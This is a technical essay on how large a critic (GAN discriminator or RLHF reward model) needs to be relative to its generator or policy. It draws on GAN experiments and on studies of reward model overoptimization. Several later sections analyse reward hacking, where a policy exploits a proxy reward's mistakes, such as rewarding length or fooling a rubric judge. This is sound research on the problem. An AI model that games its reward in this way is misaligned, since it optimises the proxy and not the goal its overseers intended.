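The inequality that limits small discriminators also explains why large ones need more data. In this case, m is the number of training images instead of the number of distinct generated ones. If m is large enough relative to p, the difference a discriminator finds between training and generated images will also hold for images outside the training set. If p is too large for the dataset, this is no longer guaranteed, and the discriminator may learn to recognize individual training images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that fully optimizing the discriminator on a finite dataset would cause overfitting.

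Parameter count doesn't fully measure this kind of capacity. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) gave upper and lower bounds on the error in estimating the neural net distance from samples, and the error depends on the size of the weights as well as the number of samples. Two discriminators with equal parameter counts can therefore need different amounts of data.

Adlam and colleagues measured underfitting and generalization in a Wasserstein GAN with spectral normalization. They kept the generator's architecture fixed and varied the discriminator from 8 to 256 channels. Each CIFAR-10 GAN trained on 25,000 small photographs of objects and animals. Alongside the original discriminator, they trained an auxiliary one with the same architecture on the same data, but it sent no gradients to the generator. They also trained independent discriminators against the finished generators.

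Generators trained against larger discriminators scored better with both the auxiliary and the independent discriminators. When the discriminators had few channels, the generator reduced the difference measured by the original discriminator to zero, but the auxiliary one still found a difference. This resembles overoptimization, with the original discriminator as the proxy and the auxiliary one as a rough substitute for the gold reward. But both discriminators had the same number of parameters, so small size can't be the whole cause. Adlam and colleagues attributed the problem to an interaction between capacity and optimization.

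On held-out CIFAR-10 test images, the original discriminator did no better than a random one, at any size. Adlam and colleagues reported no overfitting, because they used that term only when performance on new data gets worse as performance on the training data improves, and here performance on new data stayed near zero throughout. They found it puzzling that a generator could learn so much from a discriminator that failed completely on new images.

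BigGAN, a large image GAN trained on ImageNet, had the same weakness. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, its discriminator classified more than 98% of training images correctly but only 50–55% of validation images, whatever regularization its developers used. They concluded that it was memorizing the training set, but they didn't consider this a fault because they thought a discriminator's task was to supply a useful learning signal, not to generalize. The post points out that a discriminator that accepted only memorized images would reject every validation image and score close to 0%. A score near 50% therefore suggests that the BigGAN discriminator's output on unfamiliar images is more or less arbitrary.

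The amount of data also seems to affect stability. The same post quotes the BigGAN developers as saying that training on ImageNet tended to collapse without heavy regularization, while training on the much larger JFT-300M dataset remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. One commenter calculated that even 500,000 steps would cover JFT-300M only about 3.4 times, leaving little opportunity to memorize individual images. But he doubted that anyone had repeated the validation test on that dataset, so it isn't clear whether less memorization explains the stability.

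## Discriminator and generator sizes in GAN practice

Theory doesn't give a parameter count for the discriminator, so GAN developers have had to choose one by experience. Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial reported that the discriminator was usually deeper than the generator and sometimes had more filters in each layer. He suggested that a discriminator may need the extra capacity to estimate the ratio of real to generated density correctly. Another possibility he raised is that the difference is a side effect of mode collapse, in which a generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same image. Generators rarely used their full capacity, so developers saw little benefit in enlarging them. Goodfellow expected generators to grow if researchers solved mode collapse, but was unsure whether discriminators would grow in proportion.

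### Sizes in a family of transformer GANs

The published size of a GAN may leave out the discriminator, because a user needs only the generator to make images. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) compares its largest model, at 602 million parameters, with GigaGAN at 569 million and BigGAN at 112 million. The 602 million figure counts only the generator.

Elsewhere, the paper gives the generator and discriminator sizes for four versions of its model, the Generative Adversarial Transformer (GAT). Both networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each version learned to generate images of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A separate pretrained network compressed each 256×256-pixel photograph into a 32×32 grid, and the GAT networks worked on these grids. All four versions trained for 50,000 steps, or about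 20 passes through the data.

The usual measure of success for such models is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained image classifier turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the features of real images (r) with those of generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ is the mean of the features, Σ is their covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If that feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images, a generator whose images all have a value of exactly 2 gets an FID of 1. FID therefore rises when generated images lack variety, as well as when they are unrealistic. It also depends on the number of images sampled. GAT-S, the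 smallest version, has an FID of 15.2 with 50,000 generated images and 22.1 with 5,000.

| Version | Layers | Width | Generator parameters | Discriminator parameters | Size ratio | FID (50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 12 | 384 | 29.4 million | 39.2 million | 1.34 | 15.2 |
| GAT-B | 12 | 768 | 116.8 million | 104.7 million | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| GAT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 408.8 million | 323.0 million | 0.79 | 4.6 |
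| GAT-XL | 28 | 1,152 | 602.3 million | 467.7 million | 0.78 | 4.0 |

From the smallest version to the largest, the generator grows about 20-fold and the discriminator about 12-fold. In the family M(N) = c · N^γ, these two endpoints give γ = 0.82. A straight line describes the sizes better, though. The formula

discriminator = 17.3 million + 0.748 × generator

reproduces all four discriminator sizes to within about 0.1 million parameters. As the networks grow, the fixed 17.3 million matters less and the ratio approaches 0.75.

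The architecture probably explains this number. In each version the two networks have the same depth and width, but every generator layer has additional weights that adjust it to the random input and the image class. A standard transformer layer of width C has about 12C² weights. If the adjustment sets two scales for each of the layer's two parts, it adds about 4C², so a discriminator layer has 12/16, or 0.75, as many weights as a generator layer. The ratio is nearly constant among the larger models because both networks follow one template, not because of a search for the best ratio.

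The improvement in FID isn't evidence that a falling ratio helps either, since both networks grew at every step. Hyun and colleagues also fitted a curve to the four versions, with FID proportional to total training compute to the power −0.456, so ten times the compute lowers FID by about 65%. That compute includes both networks, and the GAT-XL point comes from a run twice as long as the others.

Hyun and colleagues report that the GAT discriminator accounts for most of the training compute. It has to score both real and generated images, and its loss includes a gradient penalty that requires scores for slightly noisy copies of both. GAT-XL's critic therefore uses more compute than its generator, despite a size ratio of 0.78.

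### Splitting a fixed number of filters

Baskerville and colleagues tested balance more directly by dividing 128 filters between the generator and discriminator of a DCGAN. They used five layers in each network and trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks were essentially mirror images, so moving filters from one to the other changed little apart from their sizes.

The experiment tested predictions from a physics model. Baskerville and colleagues had modelled a GAN as two interacting spin glasses, which are systems of many parts with random interactions, and used their energies to represent the losses of the two networks. The model predicted that the lowest possible discriminator loss would be nearly the same over a broad range of size splits between the networks, centred on an even split, and that the split would not affect the generator's loss. The first prediction held in real GANs, but the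 generator's loss did depend on the split.

A low loss is weak evidence of good images. The generator's loss falls when its images improve, but it also falls when the discriminator gets worse at detecting generated images. Baskerville and colleagues describe a failed state in which the discriminator accepts everything and the generator's loss is low. Their experiment followed the method of an earlier one on the generator's random input, in which they took the lowest loss that each network reached during training and averaged it over 30 runs. The two networks may have reached their lowest losses at different times, so two low values don't show that both losses were low at once. The losses in the earlier experiment also varied greatly between runs with the same settings.

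Even if the losses reflected image quality, a broad range of good splits would allow very different size ratios. If good splits ranged only from 48 discriminator and 80 generator filters to 80 and 48, the discriminator's inner layers would have between 0.36 and 2.8 times as many weights as the generator's. The range is this wide because the number of weights in an inner layer grows with the square of the network's width.

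### Varying the depth of both networks

Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian (2021), in *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs*, measured the generated distribution itself. They also trained every generator depth against every discriminator depth, which makes their experiment a crossed grid. They began by dividing a GAN's distance from the true distribution into three parts:

distance ≤ ε_approx + ε_optim + ε_estim

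The first, ε_approx, is the distance that remains even with the best generator the architecture allows. The second, ε_optim, is the error from minimizing the discriminator's measure of distance instead of the true Wasserstein distance. The third, ε_estim, comes from the limited number of training examples.

Enlarging the generator reduces ε_approx but can increase ε_optim, because a larger generator can produce more distributions that the discriminator fails to distinguish from the real one. Enlarging the discriminator reduces the gap between the distance it measures and the true distance, but a larger discriminator may also be more sensitive to random variation in the training sample. The theory predicts the direction of each effect but not which is largest.

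Biau and colleagues tested how well discriminators of different depths approximate the true Wasserstein distance. They drew pairs of distributions made of 1, 4, 9 or 25 bell-shaped clusters on a plane, with 40 pairs for each number of clusters. For every pair, they compared the true distance with the largest difference that a discriminator of a given depth could find. Discriminators of depth 5 tracked the true distance more closely than those of depth 2. At a fixed depth, the match worsened as the distributions became more complex, especially when the researchers pooled pairs with different numbers of clusters. A discriminator that approximates the distance adequately for a simple generator can therefore do so poorly for a generator with a wider range of outputs.

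They then trained GANs on mixtures of 1, 4 and 9 clusters, with depths of 2, 3, 5 and 7 for each network and 20 units per hidden layer. They ran each combination with five random seeds, first with unlimited samples from the true distribution and then with a fixed set of 5,000 points. Besides the Wasserstein distance, they measured recall, roughly the share of the true distribution that the generator can reproduce. Low recall is a sign of mode collapse.

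In both settings, a deeper discriminator tended to improve the distance and the recall, while a deeper generator tended to worsen them. For the mixture of nine clusters, a generator of depth 3 trained against a discriminator of depth 7 matched the data much better than when the depths were reversed. Since a deeper generator should reduce ε_approx, Biau and colleagues concluded that ε_optim was the larger term, meaning that the discriminator's errors outweighed the benefit of a more flexible generator.

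These networks were very small. With two coordinates as input, a discriminator of depth 2 has 81 parameters and one of depth 7 has 2,181, a 27-fold increase. The discriminators had the slope limit that a Wasserstein loss requires, so a plain GAN might not benefit in the same way.

Biau and colleagues repeated the test on two sets of 60,000 small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Deep generators paired with shallow discriminators again gave the worst results. If the hidden layers still had 20 units, the size ratio can't explain this. Each image has 784 pixels, so the discriminator's first layer alone would have 15,700 parameters, and going from depth 2 to depth 7 would enlarge the whole network by only 13%. The generator's last layer would be about as large, so the size ratio would stay within roughly 20% of 1 for all 16 pairs. Depth would then have changed what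 the networks could represent but barely changed their relative size.

Deeper discriminators gave better results even with 5,000 data points, so the expected penalty for a large discriminator didn't appear. The theoretical upper limit on the error from finite data falls with the square root of the number of examples and rises at least as fast as the discriminator's parameter count to the power 1.5. Doubling the parameters would therefore require at least eight times the data to keep that limit the same, though the actual error can be well below it.

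### Scaling one transformer at a time

Hyun and colleagues enlarged the GAT generator and discriminator separately. Training remained stable and FID improved in both cases, but enlarging the discriminator improved FID notably more. They concluded that better feedback helps more than additional generator capacity.

Enlarging the discriminator raises the size ratio and enlarging the generator lowers it, yet both changes improved the images, so the ratio alone can't determine quality. The result also shows that the original discriminator was too small for its generator, but not how large the best discriminator would be or whether a best size exists.

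The generator result differs from that of Biau and colleagues, whose deeper generators did worse. One possible reason is that ImageNet is much harder to model than their data. A generator with a few hundred parameters can already produce a handful of clusters on a plane, so adding capacity helps little. The two experiments also differ in the loss, the architecture and the use of pretrained features. The only finding they share is that a stronger discriminator helps.

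### Unused capacity in the generator

Goodfellow's remark about generators that waste capacity still applied to GAT. Hyun and colleagues found that the generator's early layers contributed very little in their first design. Removing one of those layers hardly changed the images, and the features in those layers were almost the same whatever random input the generator received. The discriminator gave feedback only on the final image, so the generator could learn to produce it almost entirely with its last few layers.

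To fix this, they made the generator produce an image at four different depths. They added the most noise to the earliest image and none to the last, then gave all four to the discriminator. Only coarse structure survives heavy noise, so the early layers had to learn the general layout while the later ones filled in the detail. This improved FID throughout training, and removing an early layer now changed the images considerably.

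The original GAT's generator had idle layers, so its ratio of working discriminator parameters to working generator parameters was higher than the ratio calculated from the published counts. Fixing such a fault in one network changes the working ratio but not the published one.

### Training speed as a substitute for size

A developer can strengthen a discriminator without enlarging it by training it for more steps, although GAT keeps to the one discriminator step per generator step that Goodfellow favoured. Extra steps bring the discriminator closer to the best function its architecture can represent, but the architecture still limits how much diversity a small discriminator can detect.

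The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, has a similar effect and interacts with size. Hyun and colleagues explain the interaction with a single output w·x, where x is a list of C inputs. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and η the learning rate. One gradient step changes w by −η·g·x, which changes the output for the same x by

−η · g · ‖x‖²

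Normalization layers keep the variance of each input near 1, so ‖x‖² is about C. The output therefore moves by an amount proportional to η·C, and a network twice as wide changes its outputs about twice as fast at the same learning rate.

They compensated by making the learning rate inversely proportional to width. GAT-S used 0.0004, and GAT-B, which is twice as wide, used 0.0002. To test the rule, they trained each model with the other's learning rate. FID, measured on 5,000 generated images, rose from 22.1 to 26.4 for GAT-S because it learned too slowly, and from 15.6 to 56.7 for GAT-B because its training diverged. GAT-B had the same size ratio of 0.90 in both runs, but with the wrong learning rate it did far worse than the smaller GAT-S.

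Tests that widen only one network are harder to interpret because, at the same learning rate, a wider discriminator also changes faster relative to the generator. Arora and Zhang kept their other settings fixed when they widened the discriminator of a DCGAN, so faster learning could have caused some of the effect they observed. A developer can also make the discriminator learn faster than the generator by giving it a higher learning rate, without adding parameters to either network.

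### Better features in the discriminator

Goodfellow's tutorial gives an early example of improving a discriminator by changing what it learns. GANs produced much better images when their developers used class labels, even if only to train the discriminator to recognize the classes of real objects. Goodfellow wasn't sure why this worked. The labels might make optimization easier, or they might only favour features that people notice, which would make the images look better without bringing the generated distribution closer to the real one.

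He also recommended minibatch features, which let the discriminator compare an image with a batch of real and generated ones. The discriminator can then detect when the generator keeps producing unusually similar images, which it has no direct way to do if it processes one image at a time. The important change is to the discriminator's input, since the extra computation can be small.

GAT uses a pretrained network for a similar purpose. Hyun and colleagues gave each real image to both the discriminator and DINOv2, a frozen vision network that had already learned general visual features. An extra term in the discriminator's loss trained it to produce features that matched DINOv2's. The generator's loss had no such term, so the generator could benefit from DINOv2 only through the discriminator's feedback.

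| Version | Passes through the data | FID without DINOv2 features (5,000 images) | FID with DINOv2 features (5,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 10 | 51.4 | 30.1 |
| GAT-S | 20 | 39.0 | 22.1 |
| GAT-B | 10 | 35.7 | 23.1 |

After ten passes, GAT-S with the extra term scored 30.1 and GAT-B without it scored 35.7 (lower is better), although GAT-B's generator is four times as large and its discriminator 2.7 times as large. GAT-S also scored better after ten passes with the term than after 20 without it. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, because three more GAT-S runs with different random seeds scored between 28.9 and 31.2 after ten passes, a spread of about 2 points, while the term improved the score by 21. The term added less than 10% to the time per training step.

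Hyun and colleagues also continued training a GAT-B for another 10,000 steps without the term. FID rose from 15.6 to 17.7, which they attributed to the discriminator gradually losing the features it had learned. The rise is about as large as the spread between seeds for GAT-S, so it is much weaker evidence than the table.

The discriminator-to-generator size ratio of a GAN with pretrained features depends on whether the pretrained network counts as part of the discriminator. The version of DINOv2 in this experiment has about 86 million parameters. Including them raises the ratio from 1.34 to about 4.3 for GAT-S, but only from 0.78 to 0.92 for GAT-XL. One could argue for either count, since DINOv2 shapes what the discriminator learns but never scores a generated image.

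Pretrained features can also distort FID, which depends on the features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet. If the discriminator starts from similar features, the generator may learn to match them more closely than it matches real photographs. Hyun and colleagues give this warning about StyleGAN-XL, an earlier GAN with an FID of 2.30, whose pretrained discriminator lowered FID more than it improved the images. Most of these comparisons use FID as the gold reward, and this overlap in features makes it less independent of the critic. DINOv2 is a different network from the one used to compute FID, but some of GAT's improvement could have the same cause.

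Replacing the network that compresses the images with a newer one also lowered the FID of GAT-L after 20 passes from 4.60 to 3.73, measured on 50,000 images. GAT-XL had reached only 4.02 with the old network. The replacement therefore helped more than enlarging both the generator and the discriminator by almost half, although part of the gain may come from better conversion of the grids back into pixels rather than from better input features.

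### Whether GAN practice contains a stable ratio

None of these experiments establishes a fixed ratio of discriminator to generator size. GAT comes closest, with a ratio that approaches 0.75 because both networks have the same depth and width. Goodfellow, by contrast, described a practice of making discriminators deeper than generators. An even split worked for Baskerville and colleagues, but it was the middle of a broad range that worked, and they measured success by losses. In the grid of Biau and colleagues, results tended to improve up to the deepest discriminator tested, so there was no best depth from which to calculate a ratio.

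That grid suggests that the discriminator needed depends on the generator. Biau and colleagues observed that deeper generators required deeper discriminators, because such generators could produce a larger class of distributions. This favours a γ above zero, but it doesn't imply γ = 1. The observation also concerns the quality of the whole distribution, whereas the theoretical minimum discriminator size for ruling out generators with few distinct images doesn't depend on generator size.

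A constant ratio could still be the cheapest way to divide a budget, even if enlarging either network always helps. Suppose that FID follows

FID = K · M^(−d) · N^(−g)

where M is the discriminator's size, N is the generator's, and K, d and g are positive constants. Suppose also that a discriminator parameter costs c times as much to train as a generator parameter. For a fixed total cost cM + N, the lowest FID occurs when

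M / N = d / (c · g)

The best ratio is then the same at every budget. It is above 1 if the discriminator's advantage d/g exceeds its relative cost c.

The four published GAT sizes can't determine this ratio, because the two networks grew together. The fall in FID from GAT-S to GAT-XL fits both d = 0.30 with g = 0.20 and d = 0.10 with g = 0.36. If networks of equal size take equal compute to train, the first pair gives a best ratio of about 1.5 and the second about 0.3. Enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, which favors the first pair, but the discriminator takes a lot of compute to train, which lowers the best ratio. To establish a constant ratio, researchers would have to measure d, g and c at several scales and find that d/(c·g) stayed the same. They would also have to hold the loss, the learning-rate rule and the pretrained features fixed, since changes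 to the last two moved FID by as much as a fourfold change in generator size.

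## Changing reward model size or policy size one at a time

Gao and colleagues studied critic size in language models by changing the size of one model at a time. They varied the reward model's size a thousandfold while keeping the policy size fixed, then compared two policy sizes with a fixed reward model. Optimizing against larger reward models produced more gold reward, and overoptimization began later. The larger policy was five times the size of the smaller one but began to overoptimize at almost the same KL distance.

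### How gold reward rises and falls

The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. Then they optimized the policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling in some runs and PPO in others. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold reward so that one unit is one standard deviation.

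The PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, a penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", the usual answer, which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model, so its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

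Results for single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gold reward is

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and reward model. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, while a larger β makes it level off and fall sooner.

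Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has less support, and it can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy reward s, the average gold reward is

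s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every increase in proxy reward is real improvement. More noise reduces that fraction but never makes the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They associate this effect with β, which decreased as the reward model grew, and interpret the decrease as improved robustness.

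### Where the gold reward peaks

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives

d* = α/(2β), with a peak gold reward of α²/(4β)

The score peaks at distance d = α/(2β), which one caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the score peaks at 0.6 when d = 2 (4 nats), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 samples. It returns to zero at d = 4 (16 nats), which would take about 24 million samples to reach.

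For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, α − β log d* equals β, so the gold reward there is βd*. The curve returns to zero when log d = α/β. At that point d is e times d*, and the KL distance is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

The exponential makes the location of the peak very sensitive to β. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model size and vary only β, which followed an approximately logarithmic trend. The table below shows what such a trend implies, using invented coefficients in which α = 0.5 and β falls by 0.02 for each tenfold increase in the reward model's size.

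| Reward model parameters | Size ratio to a 1.2-billion policy | β (invented) | KL distance at the peak | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 20 nats | 0.90 |
| 30 million | 0.025 | 0.18 | 35 nats | 1.07 |
| 300 million | 0.25 | 0.16 | 70 nats | 1.34 |
| 3 billion | 2.5 | 0.14 | 171 nats | 1.83 |

In this example, reducing β by 30% doubles the peak gold reward and puts the peak more than eight times as far from the starting policy.

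### Looking for a threshold ratio

The real experiment covered the same range of size ratios, from 0.0025 to 2.5. Gao and colleagues found a smooth trend in β across that range, with nothing special about a ratio of 1. If a reward model had to be as large as its policy, or a tenth as large, we would expect the trend to bend near that ratio.

Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance, so the researchers left them out of the fits. These models failed before any policy was trained against them, so the failures seem to reflect a minimum size for learning the labels rather than a minimum relative to the policy.

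A developer can still set a minimum reward model size by choosing how far the gold reward must keep rising. With the invented coefficients above, the minimum would be between 30 and 300 million parameters for a target of 50 nats, and more than 300 million for 100 nats. The minimum ratio of reward model size to policy size therefore depends on the target as well as on the models.

The sweep also changed the ratio of proxy size to gold model size, from 0.0005 to 0.5. All the reward models shared the GPT-3 architecture, so a larger proxy may have agreed with the gold model partly because similar networks make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. A larger reward model might therefore have a smaller advantage with human labels.

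### A larger policy against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, although the researchers had expected the larger one to overoptimize substantially faster. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL distance from its starting point.

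Gao and colleagues saw almost no change in the peak between the 1.2-billion and 6-billion policies, which is evidence against the size ratio as the deciding factor. Enlarging the policy fivefold reduces the ratio as much as shrinking the reward model fivefold. If only the ratio mattered, the 6-billion policy with the 3-billion reward model would peak where the 1.2-billion policy does with a 600-million reward model. Under the invented coefficients, that would move the peak from 171 nats to about 90 with the 3-billion reward model, and from about 28 nats to 19 with the 12-million one.

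In the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak's location depends only on α/β, so two policies that peak at the same distance must have the same α/β. The peak's height is βd*, so the policy that gains less has a smaller β, and its α is smaller by the same factor. If the formula holds for both policies, the larger policy's curve is the smaller policy's curve scaled down vertically, so it gains less before the peak and loses less after it.

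Gao and colleagues offer one possible explanation by treating reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is evidence that updates it. A larger policy may model the human-written examples it learned from more accurately without being any better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

These results suggest that the effect of critic size, a, is clearly positive and the effect of policy size, b, is near zero. The ratio γ = b/a would then be close to zero if the outcome is the KL distance at which overoptimization begins. But two policy sizes can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues describe this part of their work as brief. They also used mostly default PPO settings and ran all the reported experiments on one set of prompts, although they mention visually similar results in a second environment.

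### Training data as a rival to size

A reward model can also improve with more training comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Repeating the same comparisons improved the reward models much less than adding new ones. A reward model that always gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged across model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. With 8,000 different comparisons, it fell to 0.655. The four passes over 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement in gold reward.

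Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to rise above chance. Gao and colleagues warn in a footnote that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup. The warning doesn't apply to the comparison of policy sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also hypothesizes that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. Size would then matter only by lowering the loss, much as a teacher's size affects distillation only through the teacher's cross-entropy. The paper reports weak evidence for this hypothesis from best-of-1,000 sampling.

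Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law for the effect of data. Let M be the number of comparisons (not the critic's size, as in earlier formulas) and K the largest KL distance allowed. Their law states that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derived it from a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses. The gold rewards of these responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

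σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL limit in this bound is measured from the starting policy, which chooses without knowing the rewards and so gains nothing on average. A policy within KL distance K of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Near the starting policy, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve also rises in proportion to √KL.

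The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data give no information about other responses, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, for an average gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 0.01, increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful KL budget from 6.4 to 8.7 nats. The limit on the gain rises by about 17%, from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a proxy whose gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when the data and KL budget are large.

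This law doesn't depend on the size of the critic or the policy. The upper limit holds for every way of training a proxy on the comparisons, so in the model a larger critic can't make up for missing data. Real critics partly escape this limit because pretraining gives them some information about good answers. A language model can often grade answers without being trained on comparisons, while a judge in the model would do no better than chance without them.

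Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated the responses, so the proxy-to-policy size ratios were 0.15, 0.43 and 1. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each reached with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 8,192.

For the 0.6-billion proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic formulas fitted almost equally well for this proxy. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better.

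Each proxy size had its own fitted constants, so the experiment doesn't show that critic size is unimportant. Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The number of prompts also grew with the size of the dataset, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so prompt variety could account for much of the improvement. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to maths questions and found that, for the same amount of data, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to each question.

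### Later experiments with larger reward models

Hou and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. With PPO and four sampled responses per prompt, the policy's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before training to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger. With 16 responses per prompt, the scores were 53.0 and 53.6. For the smaller reward model, increasing the responses from four to 16 added 0.7 points, more than half the 1.2 points gained by using the larger reward model with four responses.

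The larger reward model helped consistently on reasoning tasks but not elsewhere. On AlignBench, a test of general response quality in Chinese, the policy did better with the smaller reward model. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preference data. If so, a larger critic is worth using only with better labels.

Image generation shows a stronger effect. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators against reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each reward model compared a new image with a reference image for the same prompt. The reward was the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked whether the new image was better. The generator received the gradient of this reward, as in a GAN, but the reward model stayed frozen. Human evaluators then checked how well the generated images matched their prompts.

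| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons | FLUX.1-dev, human alignment score | Seedream-3.0, human alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

FLUX.1-dev got more than half its total improvement from the smallest reward model. Seedream-3.0, which started with a higher score, got only 7% of its improvement from that model and kept improving up to the largest. This pattern is consistent with a better generator needing a better critic, although the two generators differ in many other ways.

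Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison using Seedream-3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth as many parameters as the full model. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the 26-billion-parameter one raised the Lite version's score by 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3, and the full version's by 3.2 points. They concluded that larger generators need correspondingly larger reward models to reach their full potential.

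"Commensurately" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The larger generator benefited more from the same upgrade, which favours a γ above zero but doesn't show how fast the required size grows. Both generators were still improving with the largest reward model, so neither showed an optimum or a floor from which to calculate a ratio.

Wu and colleagues also report that larger reward models are more resistant to reward hacking, based on the greater variation in rewards late in training. Low variation can be a sign of mode collapse, but it can also occur when the generator has learned to satisfy every prompt about equally well. Reward variance also doesn't measure the gap between proxy and gold reward. The human scores are closer to a gold reward, but showing overoptimization would require such scores throughout training.

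Changes other than size also helped. Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model on written explanations of its judgments raised Seedream-3.0's score from 81.6 to 83.6. This was almost two-thirds of the gain from switching to the 26-billion-parameter model.

### Later experiments with larger policies

In another set of runs, Hou and colleagues kept the reward model at 32 billion parameters and increased the policy from 9 to 200 billion, which reduced the ratio of reward model size to policy size from 3.6 to 0.16. The average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9%. With a 200-billion-parameter reward model, gains also shrank as the policy grew. Hou and colleagues suspected that inaccurate reward models were the cause, but larger policies also start with better answers and have less to gain. The experiment compared benchmark scores before and after training, so it can't separate these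 causes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the judge's mistakes directly. For each question, their judge had a list of weighted criteria, such as facts a good medical answer should include, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later graded the same responses. At every checkpoint, 25 training steps apart, the researchers calculated an "exploitation rate", which was the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three stronger models rejected.

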